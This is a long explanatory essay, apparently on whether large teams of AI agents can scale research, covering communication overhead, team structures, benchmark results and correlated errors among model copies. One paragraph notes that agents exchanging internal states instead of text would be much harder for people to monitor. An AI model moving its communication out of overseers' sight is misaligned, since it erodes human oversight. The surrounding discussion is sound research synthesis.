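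Almost nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the argument. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time and see when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. They could then invest in better coordination tools and see how much larger the groups can get before this happens. Without a fixed time, the problem's growing difficulty could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel.

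*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell's technical paper on the model, suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT as well. Different people could have found the improvements at the same time if each one works separately, but if some help only in combination with others, those probably had to be found in order.

### Does adding agents add intelligence?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly gets problems solved sooner, while the ability to solve harder problems levels off very quickly and may stop improving altogether. He finds that the gains in curves based on experiments are far lower than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would repeatedly make breakthroughs on the hardest problems without major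 advances in how agents divide them.

Naam's comparison takes each curve's gain from one to ten agents as one unit and extends the curves to a billion agents. This makes the gap look dramatic, but the result is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If ability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in agents, as it roughly would with independent attempts, a hundred agents gain two units and a billion gain nine. If progress instead follows a growth model with λ = 0.5, a hundred agents gain 4.2 units and a billion gain about 14,600. The two curves differ by a factor of about two at a hundred agents and more than 1,600 at a billion, so small experiments have to be very precise to be of much use in predicting what a billion agents would gain. Naam accepts that there is less data than he would like and that new evidence may change his estimates.

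Some of the evidence does favour him. He reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship followed a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1, far below the values of λ discussed above. This is only a rough indication, because using more tokens is not the same as adding researchers, and OpenAI's experiments also need chips.

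Direct comparisons of teams with single agents are mostly discouraging too. Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) gave six multi-agent systems and a single agent the same tools and model, GPT-4.1. At most one of the six beat the single agent on average over ten benchmarks, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but newer ones have not clearly reversed the result. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the scores of teams and single agents differed significantly in only one of the four settings. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also examines when teams beat single agents. Mieczkowski and colleagues report that, in an earlier version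 of that paper, teams tended to help on work that divides well and could do harm on sequential work.

One reply to Naam is that the growth models may require only more speed. They predict how fast a field advances, while his curves describe how hard a problem a team can solve. A field that progresses through many separate, moderately difficult improvements could advance much faster without anyone solving harder problems than before. Naam would probably answer that self-improving AI also needs conceptual breakthroughs. Whether agent teams can produce them is what he calls "the harder question". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, is a possible example of such a breakthrough. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is also unsure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

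The best experimental reply is *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which compared independent agents with teams whose members had no fixed roles but could share findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of *k* agents succeeded as often as 4*k* independent ones, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent solved.

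The gains extended to tasks closer to research. Four communicating agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits, and they produced one of 1,957 bytes with 99.4 percent accuracy. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best earlier human solution was 2,461.

This is good evidence that a team can extend its reach by sharing partial results, as in the 20-step example. It doesn't entirely refute Naam. If ability rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in agents, making a team as effective as four times as many agents adds only 0.6 of a unit, although the gain would be larger if the team's advantage kept growing with much larger teams. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computing is scarce or when there is no clear measure of progress.

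## The cost of communication

Agents that share partial results can outperform the same number of agents working alone, but writing and reading messages takes effort. This effort can grow much faster than the team, because a group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten members have 45 possible pairs, a hundred have 4,950, and a million have about 500 billion.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to communicate with. An AI team can avoid most of the training by adding copies of an agent that already knows the project, but it still has to redivide the work and keep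 more members informed.

### What communication costs an AI team

*Communication overhead* is the time, computation and information that a group loses when its members communicate. For language models, the most visible part is tokens. Suppose every agent sends one 200-token update to all the others. Each agent reads about 20,000 tokens in a team of 100 and about 200,000 in a team of 1,000. The larger amount would fill the context windows of many models before they had done any work. Altogether, the team of 1,000 reads about 200 million tokens per round of updates.

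Agents also wait for one another. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. An agent receives messages only at the start of its next turn, so it may carry out a plan before it sees a warning that the plan is wrong. An agent that needs an answer has to stop, guess or work on something else.

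The loss of information is harder to measure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent keeps its whole history in one context, while a team has to compress what its members know into messages. If each summary keeps 90 percent of the important details it receives, about 73 percent remain after three summaries.

### Gunther's universal scalability law

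Amdahl's law leaves these costs out, so it never predicts that extra workers will do harm. Neil Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula that adds a cost for every pair of members. He developed it for computer processors and calls it the universal scalability law:

relative output = *n* / (1 + σ(*n* − 1) + κ*n*(*n* − 1))

Relative output is how much *n* members produce in a given time, compared with one member.

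- The *n* on top is what the group would produce if its members never got in one another's way.
- The term σ(*n* − 1) represents *contention*, or queuing for something that only one member can use at a time, such as a file or a coordinator's attention. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law and σ is the serial fraction.
- The term κ*n*(*n* − 1) represents *coherency*, the work of keeping everyone's information consistent. It grows with the number of pairs.

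Suppose the contention coefficient σ is 0.02, the coherency coefficient κ is 0.0001, and one member would need 1,000 hours to finish a job. With 99 members, the evenly divided work takes 10.1 hours, contention adds 19.8 hours and coherency adds 9.8. The group finishes in 39.7 hours, about 25 times as fast as one member would. Each extra member adds six minutes of coherency work. A 100th member would save only about that much time by taking a share of the job, so adding one would not finish the job sooner.

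The best size comes from the formula *n*\* = √((1 − σ)/κ), which gives 99 here. Beyond that, output falls:

| Members | Relative output with κ = 0 | Relative output with κ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 99 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 49.8 | 0.98 |

Ten thousand members together would produce slightly less than one member working alone. The coherency overhead would barely affect a team of ten, so small experiments could easily miss a problem that ruins a large team.

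These values of σ and κ are only illustrative, and the law describes a worst case. Gunther derives it from a queue of broken machines waiting for one repairer, and shows that it applies when all the machines break down at once. A team that staggers its requests could therefore do better. The law also assumes that κ stays the same as the group grows, but a growing group can reorganise. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) discusses the same formula for groups of robots, where the central assumption is again that administrative overhead grows with the square of the group's size.

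Some small AI teams perform better as agents are added, then worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams using the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8 percent on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.5 percent with four and 64.7 percent with eight. The decline persisted when the experimenters held the context length fixed, so they attribute it to coordination overhead rather than the difficulty of reading long contexts. But judging by the percentages, the test appears to have had only 51 questions, in which case the team of eight got just four fewer right than the team of four.

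### Organising a team to need fewer links

If the coherency cost comes only from links that members actually use, a team can lower κ by leaving most pairs unconnected. Here are four ways to connect 1,000 agents:

| Structure | Links | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent contacts every other | 499,500 | Time and context for the work itself |
| A hierarchy in which each agent reports to one leader | 999 | Detail, and speed when leaders are busy |
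| One shared record that everybody reads and edits | 1,000 | Certainty that others have seen a change |
| Six contacts for each agent | 3,000 | Quick access to distant agents' findings |

The hierarchy has one five-hundredth as many links as the fully connected team. If κ in Gunther's formula falls by the same factor, 1,000 members produce 47 times as much as one member instead of eight times. But members also have to queue for their leaders' attention, which raises σ. If σ rises from 0.02 to 0.05, output drops to about 20 times that of one member. In this example, the hierarchy still produces much more than the fully connected team, but contention has replaced much of the coherency overhead.

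The teams in *Avalon-M1* became more hierarchical during training, although nobody told them to appoint leads. In software projects, the share of "lead" engineers among the specialists the CEO hired rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent. Other specialists read the lead's record of its work 15 times as often as they read a colleague's. The CEO read the remaining specialists' records 89 percent less than in teams without a lead, which saved reading but left it dependent on one agent's view of the project. The leads mostly wrote code and used only 6.5 percent of their actions for coordination, compared with 31 percent for the others.

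Zarov and colleagues also measured how coordination time grew with team size. Teams with a CEO and one specialist spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination, and teams with a CEO and eight specialists spent 30 percent. If each link takes 12 percent of an agent's time, a fully connected team of nine would spend 96 percent of its time coordinating, and a simple hierarchy would spend 21 percent. The real teams were much closer to the hierarchy. They may still have talked too much, because the larger teams earned their best rewards when they spent 15 to 20 percent of their time on coordination. Teams that barely coordinated also did worse than average.

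A shared record lets an agent write something once instead of telling every colleague separately. In *Avalon-M1*, agents could choose to receive every post in a channel, receive short previews, or mute the channel and search it later. As teams grew, the number of pairs exchanging private messages rose in proportion to the number of specialists, while reading of the shared archive rose slightly faster. The agents kept private conversation sparse and relied on public records, but the teams had at most eight specialists, so it is hard to know whether larger teams would do the same.

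Shared records work badly if agents can't make sense of them. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for agents to combine scattered data: direct messages, broadcasting every message to everyone, and shared files. Shared files produced fewer correct answers than direct messages with all three models tested. They did worse than broadcasting only with DeepSeek-V3.1 and slightly better with the other two models, although the paper describes them as consistently worse.

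Sparse links save the most reading when agents need only their neighbours' results, as when each works on an adjacent part of a program. They are risky when any agent could make an important finding. If each agent has six contacts, a finding needs at least five rounds of messages to reach all 1,000 agents, and some may duplicate the work in the meantime. In one *SILO-BENCH* run with 100 agents, an agent that had heard from only 28 of them answered 208 when the correct answer was 114.

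### Which tasks repay the cost

The most thorough comparison of team structures is the one by Kim and colleagues. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

- *Independent* agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs together without checking them.
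- *Centralised* teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigned work and combined the results.
- *Decentralised* teams debated among themselves.
- *Hybrid* teams had an orchestrator and also let the other agents talk to one another.

All of them had the same tools, instructions and overall budget for reasoning. These are the average success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
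|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third studies the effect on operations. The centralised teams did 81 percent better than the single agent. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and then crafts the object. A team might assign each of these short, sequential steps to a different agent, although one agent could easily do them all. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at crafting, by 39 to 70 percent.

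Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent, above which adding agents tended to make results worse. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. Some averages did not fit the rule, as decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks. In the later journal version, Kim and colleagues treat the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system and do not claim it is universal.

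Part of this effect is unavoidable, because a score of 35 percent leaves much more room for improvement than a score of 63 percent. The threshold is also relative to the model. A stronger model will solve more of today's tasks alone, but teams may then help with harder tasks that it usually fails. So the finding doesn't show that better models will make teams pointless.

The study's "error amplification" figures estimate the extra work that mistakes caused during a run. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed more than half the time, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. Across all six benchmarks, independent teams succeeded 37 percent of the time and single agents 47 percent, while the other three kinds of team were all within two percentage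 points of the single agents. Checking work before combining it therefore seems valuable, but the difference in finished tasks is modest.

Communication used up much of the teams' budget. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the team's size roughly triples the number of turns. Turns therefore grow faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of pairs of agents. Extrapolating the curve to a team of ten gives about 157 turns, but it was fitted to teams of at most four.

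### Combining scattered information

A team must communicate if each member holds only part of the data. *SILO-BENCH* creates this situation in 30 tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, such as finding the largest number in a list, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. The middle level includes running totals, where each agent needs its neighbours' results. The hardest level includes sorting the whole list, and information may have to travel between any two agents.

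Liu and colleagues divided the data equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, who could exchange messages over several rounds. The total amount of data grew with the team, so each agent held the same amount whatever the team's size. All the agents in a team ran the same model, which was DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The researchers compared the teams with a single agent that received all the data at once.

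With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of teams of two was 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's, depending on the difficulty level. For teams of 50, it was 46 percent lower at the easiest level and 80 percent lower at the middle level, and they never succeeded at the hardest. The single agent became easier to match as the data grew, since its own success rate at the hardest level fell from 80 percent on the smallest task to 27 percent on the one for 50 agents, but the teams' success rates fell even faster.

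The messages often contained what the agents needed. In many failed runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough other agents, or collected everything and then made a mistake. One agent answered 619 instead of 620. In another run, 100 agents produced 12 different answers to a single calculation. Liu and colleagues infer that current models communicate fairly well but are poor at combining what they receive. Ordinary software does all these tasks perfectly, though, so a sensible team would probably write a program instead of exchanging numbers. The results are more worrying for information that only a language model can interpret, such as the findings of 50 reports.

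### Team size and Brooks's law

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested whether something like Brooks's law applies to AI teams. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all using a version of the model Kimi K2, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The agents had fixed roles, including product manager, architect and engineer. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

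This result is little evidence about the best size for a team. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent has less to do, and the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent used the fewest. Showing that eight agents did better than four or sixteen would require comparing the quality of the applications or the time each team took.

Wu and colleagues tested organisation separately, with a different model and five applications. Their "surgical team", named after an idea of Brooks's, has a central coordinator and specialists who contact one another only when their work requires it. It completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so better organisation may not be the main reason it completed more.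 In a comparison with the coding agent Claude Code, the surgical team completed 86 percent of the functions and Claude Code completed 82 percent. The team used about as many tokens and took a third longer. Wu and colleagues didn't try the surgical structure at different sizes, so their results don't show whether it allows a team to grow larger before efficiency declines.

### Limits of groups or limits of current models

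Any group needs some communication to coordinate, however intelligent its members are. If 100 agents each hold a different part of a list and all of them have to produce the whole list in order, each needs the other 99 parts in some form. If every pair has to reach its own agreement, the number of agreements grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

The cost of each exchange depends on how well the members communicate. On the same *SILO-BENCH* tasks with the same choice of links, teams using DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 37 percent of the time and teams using Qwen3-Next succeeded 8 percent. Some of this gap probably reflects ability at the tasks themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, blames a lack of social intelligence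 rather than a lack of coding skill.

If she is right, training should help, and *Avalon-M1* gives some evidence that it does. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, learned from rewards that depended on the whole team's result. On 16 benchmarks, a team of a CEO and up to eight specialists scored 3.6 points higher on average than a single agent. Nemotron 3 Super, which another developer trained from the same base model, scored 2.7 points lower in the same kind of team than alone. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Nemotron's single agents used different software that suited them better, and its teams had never practised with the new tools. But unfamiliarity with the tools is also a limit of the set-up rather than of groups in general.

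How well a team does also depends on what it is compared with. When one Avalon agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, it recovered about four-fifths of the team's gain, but the team finished about three times as fast. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, which is a good way to compare their efficiency. A population of AI instances could be inefficient by this standard and still outdo humanity if it had enough chips and could use them all at the same time.

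Training did not remove the limit on team size. Zarov and colleagues ran their teams for up to 12 hours on open-ended research and engineering problems. The single agent led for roughly the first 25 minutes, while the teams were hiring and planning. Teams with up to two or four specialists then moved slightly ahead and stayed there, but teams with up to eight finished just below the single agent. The largest teams also did worse than single agents on coding benchmarks.

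Stronger models seem to support larger teams. Zarov and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which teams running Claude Opus 5.5 kept improving as they grew to 100 agents, with diminishing returns. They also note that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a group of about 10,000 agents running at once. If σ were 0.02, output would peak at that size only if κ were about one hundred-millionth, 10,000 times lower than in the example above. The group may have been larger than was useful, since OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent. Even so, declines at four or eight agents look more like limits of particular models and set-ups than a general limit on AI teams.

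### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and what might come next. Writing the token reduces these lists to one choice from a fixed vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 8,000 16-bit numbers carries up to 128,000 bits. If one agent could pass these numbers directly to another, the receiver might get more of what the sender had worked out without reconstructing it from text.

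Sharing internal states directly, like sharing weights, suits copies of one model, while agents running different models would need some way to translate. People would also find such messages much harder to monitor than text. Kim and colleagues mention direct sharing as a way to avoid the overhead of text, but only as a possibility for future research, and all their teams communicated in words. Most of the extra bits may also be irrelevant to the receiver, so the real gain could be far smaller than the raw difference in bits.

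Reducing the effort each message takes would not change how the number of pairs grows with team size. In the example with σ = 0.02, cutting the effort per exchange by a factor of 100 would raise the best team size from 99 to about 990. Output at the best size would rise only from 25 to about 45 times that of one member, because most of the remaining loss would come from members waiting for the same resources.

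## Variety of ideas among copies of one model

Even if communication took no time or effort, a team would gain little from extra members who all thought alike. When members combine their estimates, only the errors they don't share cancel out. When they search for something, they cover more ground if they start from different places. Copies of one model are an extreme case because they share the same weights, and therefore many habits and blind spots.

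### The effective number of independent members

Suppose *n* members each estimate next year's wheat harvest, and the group averages the estimates. Each member's error has variance *V*, which measures how widely estimates scatter around the truth. The correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

The variance of the sum of the errors has *n* terms of size *V*, one for each member, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size ρ*V*, two for each pair. Dividing by *n*² gives

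variance of the average error = *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The average of *k* independent members would have variance *V*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that would do as well as the actual group:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

A group of 1,000 members with a correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent members. The first ten are equivalent to 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6.

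The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the correlation ρ in place of the serial fraction. A group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent members. For a thousand members to be worth 500 independent ones, the correlation would have to be about 0.001.

### When a group can pick its best idea

Correlation among copies does less harm if the group can recognise its best attempt and discard the rest. In Henrich's equation, improvement depends on β, the spread of learners' results. Exact copies that all did the same thing would have a β of zero and would never discover anything.

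Suppose instead that all the learners share 30 percent of the variance in results. The shared part affects everyone equally, so it doesn't help the next generation choose whom to copy. The remaining spread is √0.7, or about 84 percent, of the original. If the distribution keeps the same shape, the gain from copying the best person falls by about 16 percent. Even if 70 percent of the variance is shared (a correlation of 0.7), the group keeps about 55 percent of the gain.

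Shared blind spots are worse, because extra attempts at a problem that no copy can solve are useless. If copies have a one-in-100 chance of solving each problem in one tenth of a set and no chance on the rest, their average chance is one in 1,000. With a one-in-1,000 chance on every problem, a thousand attempts at each would solve about 63 percent of them, but these copies solve only 10 percent. Yet the correlation between two attempts is only about 0.009, which most people would call negligible.

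### Can diverse groups beat the ablest?

A developer choosing a team may have to trade ability for variety. Hong and Page (2004) simulated this choice in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their simple agents looked for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried them in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three led to one. The next agent then started from that point.

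Over 50 trials, the ten agents with the best individual scores averaged 92.6 as a group, while ten random agents averaged 94.5. The best agents tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. The random agents were also only slightly weaker individually. In one typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with four main conditions:

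- Every agent finds a solution at least as good as the one it starts from.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one agent can improve on it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Suppose we draw a large number of agents at random, with repeats allowed. By the theorem, for some group size, a random group will do better than an equally large group of the best agents drawn.

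The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem adds little to its assumptions. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, and each agent is picked by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six kinds, which together always find the best solution. But the best fifty agents from 10,000 rolls will be fifty copies of the top agent, which do no better than one copy. Employers can't hire this way because they can't clone people. Thompson also found that the theorem needs a further condition, that no two solutions have the same value. She thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group.

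Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) defend the Hong-Page theorem against some of this criticism in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They say that Page easily repaired the missing condition and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. In their replication, nine random agents beat the nine best in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) sides with Thompson, rejects Page's reply and proposes an opposing theorem called "Ability trumps diversity".

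Grim and colleagues raise a more useful objection of their own. The values on the circle are random, so step lengths that work well on one circle are no better than any others on the next, and the "best" agents are just the luckiest. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in value, ability began to carry over from one problem to another, and groups of experts typically won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* also concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. That leaves roughly Mayo-Wilson's modest lesson that choosing the best individuals doesn't always produce the best team.

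Thompson's complaint about clones is weaker for AI, because developers can run fifty copies of their best model. She remarks that ten copies of one algorithm, told to paint a house, would paint the same wall ten times. Copies of a language model would vary more than that, because their output is partly random and someone can assign each copy a different wall, but they would vary less than ten human painters.

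### Why constant sharing can reduce variety

A group can also lose variety by communicating too much. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) used a computer task in which groups of six people tried to develop a remedy for a virus. The participants were 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* Each person had 72 trials and combined three ingredients at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. To get beyond the third ingredient on either path, a group needed the third ingredient from both.

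In fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every trial. Partially connected groups were split into three pairs. At first, people in these groups saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th trial they occasionally visited another pair.

Seven of the 12 partially connected groups found both third-level ingredients and went on to combine them, while none of the fully connected groups found both. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, but on average they found their best remedy after only 35 trials.

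The fully connected groups failed because their members sensibly copied each other's good results. When someone found a good ingredient on path A, the others usually adopted it within two trials. Starting on path B would then have meant lower scores for a while, so nobody explored it. The agents that shared skill files in Jha and colleagues' experiment narrowed their search in much the same way.

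Separating people did not always help. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same path. If each pair chose by coin toss, all three would follow the same path in a quarter of groups, or three out of 12. Copies of one model may share much stronger preferences. If each pair of copies chose path A 90 percent of the time, all three pairs would follow the same path in 73 percent of groups. Isolating copies is therefore useful only if something also makes them start differently.

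The experiment's setup favoured partial connection, because its best remedies required both paths and copying was easy. Derex and Boyd mention an earlier experiment in which better-connected groups did better at searching a map, where people could jump to any point. In practice, small isolated groups may also lose skills that are hard to learn, so Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, favour an intermediate amount of separation. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may suit skills that are hard to pass on, and sparse ones may suit skills that are easy to learn and evaluate. Since agents can copy files exactly, AI teams might do best with less contact than human groups need, at least on work that is easy to check.

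### How similar are the answers of language models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. It used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers to measure how similar the answers were. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

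In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were not much more varied, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three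 times as often, so part of the effect remains.

The two teams also disagree about the answers to a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of these answers and found that 90.2 percent used a river, only 3.3 percent used weaving, and the rest were scattered among many other comparisons. This contradicts the description of two groups, but the answers still varied little, since about 90 percent shared one metaphor. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

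People may often choose the river too, and neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks. They found that language models' responses are much more similar to one another than people's are, as quoted in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

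### Do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied questions with definite answers, which show more directly whether errors will cancel. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance.

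Random picking is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would choose them too. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, and reports that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend. If it continues, using models from several companies will add less variety as the models improve.

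Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula for the effective number of members to groups of identical agents running the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand. Actual groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 66 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent.

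Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to *preference optimization*, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 percent. By the formula, ten copies went from being worth 1.9 independent members to 1.3. A developer would usually accept that loss in exchange for the higher accuracy, so the sameness may be partly a side effect of making models better.

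The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make the correlation unusually high. People also read the same books and share misconceptions, and many of them get the same hard questions wrong. Begin and colleagues did not measure a human group, which limits any comparison with humanity. If human errors had a correlation of 0.3, a thousand people would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent forecasters.

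### Einstein and Bohr

Trammell considers the similarity of today's AI instances a severe limitation. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. The example fits because Einstein never accepted Bohr's view of the theory, and Bohr had to defend and refine that view in response to Einstein's objections. But nobody can test what a hundred Einsteins would have done, and a hundred people with Einstein's brain but different careers might have disagreed a lot.

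Trammell doesn't expect the limitation to last. Artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains, so he thinks fine-tuning and continual learning should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. This seems plausible, but the variety has to be useful, and making a model worse is an easy way to make it disagree with its copies.

### Ways to make copies differ

**Random sampling** is the easiest method. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a model picks less likely words. Begin and colleagues found that raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between errors from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. Ten agents were then equivalent to 1.7 independent members instead of 1.2. At a temperature of 1.5 they were equivalent to 3.4, but accuracy fell to 61.9 percent. Much of the extra variety was therefore probably noise.

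**Assigned roles** add only a few words to each prompt. When Begin and colleagues gave ten agents roles such as sceptic and domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2 percent with roles and 70.4 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. Giving the agents different temperatures reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy to 66.0 percent.

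Different instructions may change the wording of answers more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea then accounted for about 35 percent of the answers that a labelling model could classify, down from 48 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase was not statistically significant.

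**Mixing different models** seems to help more. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40 between agents from different model families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten agents from different families are therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent members, while ten copies are equivalent to 1.4. Adding more agents from different families can't raise their total above 2.5.

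Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared mixed models with assigned roles directly. Teams of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven benchmarks. These are the results when each agent answered separately and the team took a majority vote:

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
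|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different roles | 8 | 66.0% |
| Three models, no roles | 4 | 71.5% |
| Three models, different roles | 2 | 76.9% |

Roles alone added half a percentage point to the best accuracy, while roles and mixed models together added more than 11. The comparison probably overstates the mixed teams' advantage, because the single-model scores are averages over three models of different ability. A fairer test would compare a mixed team with copies of the best model. All three models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even the varied teams gained little from having more than about eight agents.

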